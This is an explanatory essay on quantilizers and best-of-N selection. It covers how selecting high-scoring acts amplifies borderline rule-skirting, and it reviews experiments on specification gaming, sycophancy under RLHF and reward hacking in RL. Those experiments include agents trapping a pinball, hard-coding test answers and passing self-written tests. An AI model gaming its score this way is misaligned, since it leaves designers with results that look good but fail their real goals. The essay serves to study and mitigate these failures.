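# Quantilizers and rule-skirting in human behavior: what happens when the base distribution already contains borderline acts

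## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that optimizes only to a limited degree. An ordinary optimizing agent scores every available action and takes the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers already trust, usually the actions people would take in the same situation. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top-scoring portion. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, proposed the idea in 2015. The paper *Quantilizers* followed at an AI ethics workshop in 2016.

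If the score leaves out some kind of harm, a quantilizer guarantees that its average harm of that kind is at most a fixed multiple of the average from actions drawn from the trusted distribution. This limit therefore depends on what the distribution contains. People speed, park where they shouldn't and round their expenses up, so a distribution built from human behavior includes those acts.

### Why maximizing an incomplete score goes wrong

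Designers put into a score what they can think of and measure, and leave the rest of what they want implicit. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market but has no term for market crashes in its score. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, a maximizer adopts that plan without any malice or malfunction.

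Milder versions have already happened in simulations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It got its highest score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated walkers that evolved for speed grew long legs and fell over, since falling from a height is fast. Carey uses the term "specification-gaming" for behavior that gets a high explicit score but a poor result by the designer's own standards.

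Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat the problem as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. They call the relevant form extremal. Among typical actions, the score is correlated with what people want. Strong optimization moves the agent outside the typical range, where the two may be unrelated, and this may not be apparent under weak optimization.

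An older remedy is "satisficing", which means accepting any action that is good enough. MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of this and points out a weakness in plain satisficing. A satisficer might build a maximizer and hand over the decision, because that is an effective way to get a good-enough result. The probability that a quantilizer does this is at most a known multiple of the probability under the trusted distribution.

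### Sampling from the top fraction

Suppose a courier with a van full of parcels is scored on parcels delivered per hour, and a survey of many couriers yields the ten acts below, with the share of couriers who choose each one. The numbers are invented. The last column shows the hidden cost, which is the harm an act does that the score doesn't count. The quantilizer has no access to that column.

| Act | Frequency | Score | Hidden cost |
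|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across a crowded square | 1% | 30 | 100 |
| Leave a whole building's parcels at its front desk | 4% | 24 | 0 |
| Use the bus lane for a block | 5% | 22 | 4 |
| Double-park at each stop | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Reorder the stops to shorten the route | 10% | 19 | 0 |
| Drive just over the speed limit | 15% | 18 | 1 |
| Phone customers ahead | 10% | 17 | 0 |
| Follow the planned route | 30% | 15 | 0 |
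| Take quieter roads | 10% | 13 | 0 |
| Pause between stops | 5% | 10 | 0 |

The acts and their frequencies make up the base distribution, the trusted distribution from which the quantilizer samples. The quantilizer has one setting, q, which is the fraction of the base distribution it keeps after ranking the acts. With q = 0.1 it keeps the top tenth, which here is exactly the first three rows. It then samples from those three in their original proportions, choosing the square 10% of the time, the front desk 40% and the bus lane 50%.

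With q = 0.5 the cut-off falls inside a row. The first six acts fill 45 of the 50 points, so phoning ahead gets only five of its ten. If two acts at the cut-off have equal scores, a tie-breaking rule is needed. Carey's definition orders them arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed formula that divides the leftover probability among the tied acts in proportion to their base frequencies. The choice of rule doesn't affect anything below.

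At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates couriers. At q = 0.01 it maximizes over these ten acts, so it always drives across the square.

| q | Average score | Average hidden cost | 1/q times the base's hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 0.2 | 21.8 | 7.00 | 7.75 |
| 0.1 | 23.6 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.01 | 30.0 | 100 | 155 |

### The cost bound

The last column of that table is Taylor's guarantee, and the proof takes three steps. D(a) is the frequency of an act a in the base distribution, Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and C(a) is its hidden cost.

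First, compare the two probabilities. An act above the cut-off keeps its place, and its probability grows by the factor 1/q, because the kept fraction q has to be rescaled to add up to one. An act below the cut-off drops to zero. An act that straddles the cut-off ends up somewhere between. So for every act, without exception:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Selection can make any act at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. At q = 0.1, this cap is a factor of 10.

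Second, multiply both sides by C(a). Third, add up over all acts. The left side becomes the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the right side becomes the base distribution's average hidden cost divided by q:

Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·C(a)

By MIRI's figures, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers need only believe that the base distribution is tolerable on average. They don't need to know which acts are costly, or why.

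In the courier example, the actual cost equals the bound of 3.10 at q = 0.5, because every costly act lies in the top half and becomes twice as likely. No smaller multiple would therefore hold in general. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same result for errors in the score. If the average error is small under the trusted distribution, then in the worst case all of it falls in the fraction kept, and the average overestimate is the original error divided by that fraction. They also point out that an operator who keeps a smaller fraction may see performance seem to improve while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The bound covers only a single decision, and MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

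The second step relies on the unstated condition that no act has a negative hidden cost. A negative hidden cost is a benefit the score does not count, and multiplying by it reverses the inequality for that act.

The bound can fail if hidden costs can be negative. Suppose that following the planned route does some unscored good, because regular customers come to rely on the courier arriving at the same hour, and we count this as a hidden cost of −5. Three couriers in ten take that route, so the base distribution's average hidden cost falls from 1.55 to 0.05. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is ten times that, or 0.5, but its actual average is still 12 because it never takes the planned route. The planned route's benefit offsets the harm of other choices in the base average, but the quantilizer gets none of that benefit.

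The simplest repair is to count only harms in C. The base's average then returns to 1.55 and the bound holds again. But the guarantee no longer covers unscored good, so a quantilizer may discard all of it without violating the bound.

### The best score for a given cap

Taylor's second result is that no other procedure with the same cap on expected hidden cost gets a higher average score than the quantilizer.

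A procedure that guarantees at most 1/q times the base's hidden cost, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be, can't take any act more than 1/q times as often as the base does. If it did, all the hidden cost might fall on that act, and the guarantee would fail. So each act's probability can be at most D(a)/q. Within these limits, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring act as much probability as it can, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. In the courier's case, with a cap of 10, the square gets 10%, the front desk 40% and the bus lane the remaining 50%.

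The mixture of imitation and maximizing fails on the first half. It would drive across the square 10.9% of the time (a tenth from maximizing, plus nine tenths of 1% from imitation), almost eleven times the base frequency. Its average score would be 18.3, compared with 23.6 for the quantilizer.

The theorem leaves open how much score a quantilizer gives up relative to an unrestrained maximizer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution across the board, which significantly reduces performance, and that the method is unlikely to be worth that loss as a safeguard. The passage gives no measurements for this judgment about capable general agents, but the judgment seems reasonable for tasks where the best human-like actions fall far short of what is possible. The loss matters less where a result somewhat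 better than a good human's would be enough.

### When the guarantee is the best on offer

Taylor's bound compares a quantilizer with its base. Carey, who also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, asked the wider question of when quantilizing beats both of its extremes, plain imitation and plain optimization. The framework is the "robust reward problem". It has four parts:

- a set of possible actions;
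- an explicit reward U, which is the score;
- a distribution D of human demonstrations, which is the base distribution;
- a set of implicit rewards I that might be the true one.

The designer's true objective is U + I. The agent knows U and has the demonstrations, but it does not know I. A strategy counts as good if it does well under the worst I in the set.

If I is unrestricted, no strategy can guarantee anything. Carey therefore requires the demonstrations to be "k-adequate", meaning that the average of I over the demonstrations is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but the teacher's behavior must still reflect it. For example, a designer who never wrote "do not drive through crowds" into the score should not drive through crowds very often.

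What comes out best then depends on how good or bad the unscored effects can be.

**If unscored effects have a ceiling**, meaning they can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some number c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee of any strategy. With c = 0, Taylor's original setting, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. A positive c lowers this guarantee by a further c(1 − q)/q. For the courier with the beneficial planned route, c is 5 and k is 0.05, so at q = 0.1 the allowance for unscored effects grows to 0.5 + 45 = 45.5. The true figure is 12, so the bound holds again but is no longer informative.

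**Unscored effects are bounded below but not above.** No act's unscored effects can be worse than −c, and some may do any amount of good. A maximizer is now guaranteed at least the top score minus c, and an imitator at least the demonstrations' average score minus k. Carey proves that any strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of these two numbers, so no strategy can guarantee more than the larger one. Strict quantilizing, with q between 0 and 1, therefore has no advantage over the better of maximizing and imitating.

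If harms and benefits both have no limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some act more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. Suppose the first act does enormous harm and the second brings an enormous benefit, balanced so that they cancel out for the demonstrators. The demonstrations are still k-adequate, but the strategy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

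The third case seems to defeat the guarantee, since real actions can have large good or bad effects. Much of the problem arises because Carey's condition limits the demonstrators' average implicit reward, which lets good effects offset bad ones. If we can vouch for the stronger condition that the average *harm* in human conduct is at most k, with no credit for benefits, then the three-step proof works however much good some acts do, and true performance is again at least the average score minus k/q. The guarantee therefore depends on which condition we can honestly claim human behavior meets. The stronger one is hard to defend if ordinary acts have large and unpredictable consequences, some terrible and some wonderful. According to MIRI's notice, Taylor recognized that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in the distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

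Even in the favorable case, someone has to choose q. In the courier example, suppose score and hidden cost are in the same units and the designer knows only that the base's average hidden cost is 1.55. The guaranteed performance is then the average score minus 1.55/q, which is 15.4 at q = 1, 8.1 at q = 0.1, and highest at q = 0.55, where it is 16.6. To find the best q, the designer admits acts from the highest score down as long as the next one scores higher than the guarantee so far, so the selection includes phoning ahead (17) but not the planned route (15). More hidden cost in the base lowers the guarantee and raises the best q, which brings the quantilizer closer to imitating the base. Once the base's average hidden cost reaches about 7, the best q in this example is 1, and any selection lowers the guarantee.

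Carey's results also show that some designs that resemble quantilizers lack their guarantee. If a strategy gives any probability to an act that never occurs in the demonstrations, its worst case can be arbitrarily bad, because k-adequacy places no restriction on such acts. Many learning algorithms add a reward for imitation to a reward for score and then choose the action with the highest total. Where actions vary continuously, any exact action has a base frequency of zero, so these algorithms have no guarantee.

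### Best-of-N sampling

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page for posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-N sampling, a close relative in everyday use, draws N actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) calls it a standard technique for language models, where the score comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings. The paper cites work by Gao and colleagues that measured how best-of-N sampling over-optimizes such a proxy for quality as N grows.

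Best-of-N sampling also caps how much more likely an output can become. *BOND* (2024) shows that the exact probability of best-of-N picking a given output is the output's base probability, times a factor of at most one, times a sum of N terms that are each at most one. So no output becomes more than N times as likely, and best-of-10 has the same cap of 10 as a 0.1-quantilizer. By the three-step proof, the expected hidden cost is then at most N times the base's.

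Best-of-N sampling and a quantilizer with q = 1/N have the same maximum density relative to the base, but they spread their choices differently. Suppose all the base's actions are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows that the best of N draws lands at rank u with density N·u^(N−1), because the best draw falls below u only if all N draws do. This density rises smoothly and reaches N only at u = 1, while the quantilizer's density is flat at 1/q across the kept fraction and zero elsewhere. Best-of-10 therefore chooses from below the top tenth about 35% of the time (0.9^10). In the courier example, it drives across the square 9.6% of the time. Its average score is 22.5 and its average hidden cost is 11.1, both slightly lower than the quantilizer's 23.6 and 12, as the optimality result would suggest.

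### Human conduct as the base

The proofs work for any base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from but do not offer an answer. Taylor's suggestion, as MIRI reports it, is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Such a quantilizer falls somewhere between a human and a maximizer, because it favors effective actions but is unlikely to take strange ones. For example, if the task is to cure cancer, a plan that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease may score well, but hardly any human would carry it out. The plan therefore starts with almost no probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most a known factor. The same applies to seizing resources on a grand scale.

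Another reason to use human behavior as the base is that people already live with the harm that others ordinarily do, so that harm can serve as a baseline without anyone having to list its kinds. The base has to cover the range of things people might do, because a model that predicted one particular person's next act with near certainty would leave almost nothing to select from.

That range includes borderline acts, which skirt a rule by breaching it in a minor or arguable way or by staying only just within it. For the courier, these are driving a block in the bus lane, double-parking and driving just over the limit. Cutting across a crowded square is an outright and dangerous breach, so it is not borderline. The borderline rate is the share of the base distribution made up of borderline acts, here 5 + 10 + 15 = 30%.

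When a rule sets a measurable limit, each act also has a margin, its distance from that limit, which is negative for acts that break the rule. Under a limit of 30 miles an hour, driving at 28 has a margin of 2 and driving at 33 has a margin of −3. An act with a larger margin doesn't always have a lower hidden cost. A courier driving at 33 on an empty road at dawn may do no harm, while one driving at 29 past a school gate might do a lot.

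The cap limits rare acts but may not limit common ones. If one courier in a thousand would drive across the square, a 0.1-quantilizer would do it at most one time in a hundred. The three borderline acts together have a base probability of 30%, and ten times that exceeds 100%, so at q = 0.1 the cap doesn't limit how often the quantilizer skirts a rule.

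## When does selecting high-scoring acts favor the rule-skirting ones?

A quantilizer caps how much more common an act can become, but the actual change depends on where the act ranks. Borderline acts become more common if they tend to score better than the alternatives, and less common if they tend to score worse. If 2% of acts in the base distribution skirt a rule, a 0.1-quantilizer could skirt it anywhere from never to a fifth of the time.

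### The borderline rate after selection

Let b be the borderline rate in the base, and let t be the share of all borderline acts that rank in the top fraction q. Those high-ranking borderline acts make up b·t of the base. Rescaling the kept fraction divides that by q, so the borderline rate after selection is

b·t / q

and the lift is t/q. Since t can't exceed 1, the new rate is at most b/q, which is the 1/q cap applied to a whole class of acts.

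With b = 2%, this ceiling is 4% at q = 50%, 20% at q = 10% and 100% at q = 2%. Whenever b is at least as large as q, borderline acts could make up the entire kept fraction.

The actual rate of borderline acts can be far below the ceiling. Suppose 2% of acts in the base distribution are borderline, q = 10%, and 60% of the borderline acts rank in the top tenth by score. Then borderline acts make up 12% of the top tenth, six times the base rate. If score and rule-skirting are independent, the top tenth contains a tenth of the borderline acts, and the rate stays at 2%.

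A second form of the formula shows when the rate goes up. Let s be the share of the *other* acts that rank in the top q. The change in the borderline rate is then

b·(1 − b)·(t − s) / q

so selection raises the rate exactly when borderline acts are likelier than other acts to make the cut. In the 60% example s is about 9%, and the formula gives the ten-point rise. The factor b(1 − b) is largest at b = 50% and shrinks toward zero at either end. Where nearly everyone skirts a rule, selection has little room to change the rate.

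The courier example, with its base rate of 30%, shows how uneven the effect can be:

| q | Share of borderline acts kept (t) | Borderline rate after selection | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 3.10 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 4.67 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 7.00 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 50% | 12.0 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 20.0 |

Lowering q from 0.3 to 0.2 drops only reordering the stops, which breaks no rule, so the borderline rate jumps. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 drops all the double-parking, and the rate falls. In general, a slightly smaller q raises the borderline rate if the acts at the cut-off are less often borderline than the kept acts as a whole.

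At q = 0.05 the quantilizer never chooses a borderline act. It leaves parcels at the front desk four times out of five and drives across the crowded square one time in five. An operator who monitored only borderline acts would think the problem had disappeared, even though expected harm is at its highest level in the table.

### Where borderline acts rank

People usually skirt a rule because doing so benefits them. If the score measures that benefit, borderline acts will tend to rank high. Couriers use the bus lane to save time, which raises their score, measured in parcels per hour. In the example, the three borderline acts average 19.3 and the other seven average 16.0.

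With a different score, selection could make the same acts rarer. Customer ratings would probably favor the courier who phones ahead over the one who speeds. Some rule-skirting, such as taking a break ten minutes longer than allowed, also lowers a productivity score. So knowing how often people commit borderline acts isn't enough to predict how common those acts will be after selection. We also need to know why people skirt the rule and what the score measures.

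Hidden cost doesn't always rise with score. Quantilizing works well if many acts combine good scores with low hidden costs, and the costly acts are only a small group at the very highest scores. A quantilizer with a moderate q then samples mostly from the acts with good scores and low costs.

Even here, a poor choice of q can spoil the result. A large q admits so many mediocre acts that the quantilizer barely improves on imitation. A very small q leaves only the highest-scoring acts, as when the courier always crosses the square at q = 0.01. If only very harmful acts score high, no value of q helps, because the score itself is bad.

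An agent could instead keep every act whose score is close to the best, rather than a fixed fraction of the base. This admits fewer mediocre acts but is more likely to leave only the harmful ones at the top. If the courier's agent keeps acts that score within 10% of the maximum of 30, only the square remains. If it keeps acts within 20%, the front desk also qualifies, and the agent crosses the square one time in five. This rule also removes the fixed cap on how much more likely an act can become than it was in the base, because the share of the base near the top score could be tiny.

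A score with a ceiling can favor borderline acts less. Suppose the courier gets full marks for finishing the round by six o'clock, with no bonus for finishing earlier. All the acts that meet the deadline tie, and an agent that keeps exactly those acts samples them in their base proportions. If 60% of all acts meet the deadline and 90% of the borderline ones do, the lift is only 1.5. This is reasonably safe only if the designers know that there are plenty of ordinary, harmless ways to meet the target. They can often judge that from experience, at least for tasks that people already do.

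### The same question for best-of-N

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the corresponding result for best-of-N sampling. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the algebra holds for any behavior. Let A be 1 for acts that have the behavior and 0 for the rest, and let U be an act's score quantile, meaning the share of the base that scores no higher. Then

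change in rate = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

The covariance is positive if acts with the behavior have a higher average U^(N−1) than acts without it. The identity follows from best-of-N's density relative to the base, N·U^(N−1), which averages 1 over the base. The behavior's rate under best-of-N is the base average of A times this density, and subtracting the base rate leaves N times the covariance of A and U^(N−1). This assumes that the highest-scoring draw is unique.

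As a check, take N = 10 and a borderline rate of 2%, with the borderline acts spread evenly over the top tenth of scores. The average of U^9 among those acts is 0.651, so the average of A·U^9 over the base is 0.02 × 0.651 = 0.0130. U^9 averages 0.1 over the whole base, so the covariance is 0.0130 − 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0110. Multiplying by N gives an increase of 0.110, which raises the borderline rate from 2% to about 13%.

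With the same base, 20% of a 0.1-quantilizer's choices would be rule-skirting acts. The share for best-of-10 is 13%, because only 65% of its choices come from the top tenth (0.65 × 20% = 13%).

The position of the borderline acts also affects the two methods differently. If the acts fill the top 2% of scores, the quantilizer's rate is still 20%, and the best-of-10 rate rises to 18.3%. If they all lie between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the quantilizer never takes them, while best-of-10 takes them 4.8% of the time, more than twice their base rate.

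Best-of-N also has a ceiling on how often it returns acts of a given class, slightly lower than N times the class's base rate b. It can return a borderline act only if at least one of the N draws is borderline, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − b)^N. For b = 2% and N = 10, this is the 18.3% above. For the courier's b of 30%, it is 97%, so the ceiling provides almost no protection. The courier's actual best-of-10 rate is 52%, close to the quantilizer's 50%.

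Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for training a model against a score while penalizing departures from the original model. The idealized version of this training multiplies each output's original probability by a weight proportional to an exponential of its score. The covariance in their result is between the behavior and this weight.

They also show that the effect can reverse as optimization gets stronger. In their construction, answers that agree with the user all get a moderate score, while corrections usually score nothing but occasionally score very highly. The same reversal can happen with best-of-N. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and one answer in 200 is an outstanding correction that outscores everything else. Agreement rises from 50% to 95% at N = 10, falls to 61% at N = 100, and is below 1% at N = 1,000. A test result at one strength of selection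 may therefore not hold at another.

### Frequent mild harm and rare severe harm

The cost bound depends only on the base's average hidden cost, so it is the same for a base with many slightly harmful acts as for one with a few terrible acts if their averages match.

Suppose that in one base distribution, 2% of acts each have a hidden cost of 5, and in another, 0.1% of acts each have a hidden cost of 100. The average hidden cost is 0.1 in both, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1 in either case. At worst, it chooses a mildly harmful act in 20% of its decisions with the first distribution, or a severely harmful act in 1% with the second.

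For the severe act, the valuable part of the guarantee is the cap on its probability, though one time in a hundred may be tolerable or far too often. For the mild act, the cap is less reassuring, but no single decision can cause a loss greater than 5.

The cost bound is also too high when mild harm is common enough. Suppose 30% of acts cost a third of a point each, which again averages 0.1. The bound is still 1, but a quantilizer that always skirted the rule would cost only 0.33 per decision. If no borderline act costs more than h, borderline acts contribute at most h times the smaller of 1 and b/q to the expected cost. As q shrinks, this limit stops growing once borderline acts could fill the kept fraction, whereas the contribution of a rare severe act can keep growing until q is as small as the act's frequency.

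In the courier example, the three borderline acts contribute 0.55 to the base's hidden cost of 1.55, and the square contributes the other 1.00. At q = 0.1, the borderline acts contribute 2 and the square contributes 10. So rule-skirting is the more visible effect of selection, but most of the harm comes from the one courier in a hundred who does something dangerous.

This reasoning treats the harm from an act as fixed, but some harms grow as more people cause them. One van in the bus lane delays hardly anyone, but if half the vans in a city used it, the buses would stop running on time. The 4 points of hidden harm assigned to using the bus lane are based on 5% of couriers using it, and could be much too low for a fleet of agents that choose it half the time.

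### Choosing q when the base skirts rules

In the courier example, finding the q with the best guaranteed result meant going through the acts one by one. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a formula gives it. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and Carey's guarantee, with no credit for unscored benefits, subtracts k/q from that, where k is the base's average hidden cost. The guaranteed result is then

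1 − q/2 − k/q

A smaller q raises the average score but also the allowance for hidden cost. The two effects balance where 1/2 = k/q², so the best q is √(2k), which gives a guarantee of 1 − √(2k). When k is 0.5 or more, the best q is 1, which is plain imitation.

Suppose all of the hidden cost comes from borderline acts that cost 0.25 each. Then k is a quarter of the borderline rate:

| Borderline rate in the base | k | Best q | Guaranteed result | Ceiling on the rate after selection |
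|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 8% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 32% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% |

More rule-skirting in the base distribution calls for weaker selection, but four times as much only doubles the best q. The ceiling on borderline acts therefore keeps rising even when the designer chooses the best q, because that choice balances cost against score and doesn't separately limit how often the agent bends rules.

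The formula is also cautious. Because the relationship between hidden cost and score is unknown, it assumes that selection concentrates hidden cost as much as possible. If hidden cost were unrelated to score, the true result would be 1 − q/2 − k, and the smallest q would be best.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, assume that a designer can compare the score with the true reward on a sample of outputs, perhaps by using a slower and better judge. Their algorithm uses the sample once to find the strength of selection at which the true reward stops improving. If the score is always at odds with the true reward, the best choice is the base distribution with no selection.

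They tested this on 60,000 answers that a small language model gave to a single prompt. The score matched the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where the researchers made the two move in opposite directions. Even when only the top 5% were mismatched, a softened version of best-of-N, with its strength tuned to the sample, had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws upward. In further tests with scores learned from deliberately noisy preferences, the true reward rose and then fell in some runs.

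Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-N selection gets stronger. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of these. Suppose acts have a true reward of 1 if they rank by score between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of the best of N draws is 0.31 at N = 1, 0.42 at N = 3, 0.18 at N = 15 and 0.40 at N = 50, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold, and would make the best strength of selection easy to find, if true reward as a function of score rank changes direction at most once. Borderline acts scattered among clean ones may not meet that condition, so a designer should measure the true reward at several strengths before settling on one.

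### Quantilizers trained on human play

The most direct experimental evidence comes from Carey, who altered three standard simulated tasks so that the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Human examples | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward |
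| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game points | Points without the bumper trick |

In each task, Carey ranked whole human games by score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. The base distribution is therefore a set of complete games, and an "act" is a way of playing from start to finish. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize the score.

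Of the three tasks, Video Pinball is the closest to rule-skirting. A player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudge the table to keep it there, scoring points indefinitely. The game's programming allows the trick and human players could use it, but Carey supposed that the designer didn't want it. The true reward was the in-game score minus a penalty proportional to the time the ball spent in the trap. The effect left out of the in-game score could only be a harm, so the quantilizer's guarantee applied to this task alone.

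The optimizers exploited the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers got better true results than the optimizers in every task.

The quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, and larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the optimizer baselines but not of the imitator.

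The theory had suggested that Video Pinball would be the best case. The outcome there doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a minimum but not an improvement over imitation. Carey also names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The networks learned from a finite sample of games, and they only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. The in-game score showed no clear trend as q fell, so the selection may hardly have worked.

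It is unclear which values of q were tested. The text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The favorable Hopper result is for q = 0.01, which is outside the range in the text. The two subtotals for Hopper, 1,462 and 2,273 games, add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total.

The pinball experiment could have tested the lift formula directly, but the text doesn't report the share of human games that used the bumper trick or the share of those games that ranked in the top q. The size of the penalty was also a free choice, and a larger penalty would make any increase in trapping look worse. So these results show that quantilizing avoids the extremes of optimization in small tasks, but not whether it amplified an exploit that people already used.

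In Hopper, by contrast, selection helped for a fairly plain reason. The human games with more forward lean, which the score rewarded, also tended to have better true results, so the top-ranked games were better examples.

### Scores that favor agreement

Sycophancy is a larger test of whether position in the ranking predicts the effect of selection. The base distribution is a language model's own answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. Agreeing with a mistaken user isn't a borderline act in the sense used here, but it is also a common, usually minor fault that some raters like.

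Shapira and colleagues started from factual questions and added pressure toward a wrong answer. In some prompts the user suggested the answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers by telling the model to support the user and 64 by telling it to be accurate. Three public reward models, from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

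Agreeing answers scored higher on average than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply. The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored better and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. The sycophancy rate rose with N on the prompts where agreement scored better and fell on those where correction did.

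The second finding follows partly from the setup, because the same reward model defined the two groups and picked the winning answers. It still shows that a gap measured on answers written on instruction carries over to answers another model gives spontaneously, which the covariance identity alone doesn't guarantee. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have rewarded that style more than the agreement. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone.

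Selection pushed toward the truth on most prompts, but the overall effect depends on how strongly each group responds. In the one overall comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that would stop the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. They subtract a penalty from the score of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep the agreement rate the same after training as before, which holds the lift at 1. The model still agrees with false beliefs as often as the original did. The paper doesn't test the correction, which needs a reliable detector of agreement. The equivalent for a quantilizer would be to lower the scores of borderline acts until they are no more likely than other acts to be selected.

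Selection also favors any kind of act that the score overrates. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, had a small language model continue movie reviews in a positive tone and used a separate sentiment classifier to determine which outputs were acceptable. Over 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable outputs that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with the best of 32, even as average quality improved. With a larger pool, the winner is more often a bad answer whose score is too high by chance, especially on prompts where the model rarely writes a good one.

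The rise in these false acceptances doesn't show that bad outputs became more common overall, since the reward model correctly rejected some bad outputs at N = 1. Rho and Lee's figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 210 of at most 1,000 accepted answers were false acceptances, no more than 79% could be sound, but they report 88%. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact counts. When Rho and Lee let the system return nothing unless an answer cleared a stricter threshold, false acceptances fell to 63 and average quality dropped only slightly.

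### Does the starting rate predict growth?

If the lift were the same for every exploit, a higher starting rate would always mean more exploitation later. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested a related idea in reinforcement learning, where selection repeats over hundreds of steps. They collected 325 training runs in which language models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. Each problem had a loophole. In one set, the model could pass a test function it wrote itself. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

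The researchers defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers used the exploit. The starting rate alone didn't determine the onset, and a model that used the exploit more often before training could reach it much later than one that had hardly used it. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem also shifted the onset, even from the same starting model. The researchers mention earlier work in which the starting rate was informative, so it may matter more in some settings.

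Sampling more answers per problem could make exploitation start earlier in training. The suggested explanation is that a rare exploit has to turn up before training can reinforce it. If an exploit appears in one answer per thousand, a batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2% chance. These chances come from 1 − (1 − b)^N, the same expression that sets the ceiling for best-of-N.

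Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other outcome. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight training set-ups. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each set-up. One set-up has zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the halfway point and the scoring rule assigned the final step to all of them. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. With the simulator's help, the researchers also designed and chose orderings of the problems that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, relative to four standard orderings.

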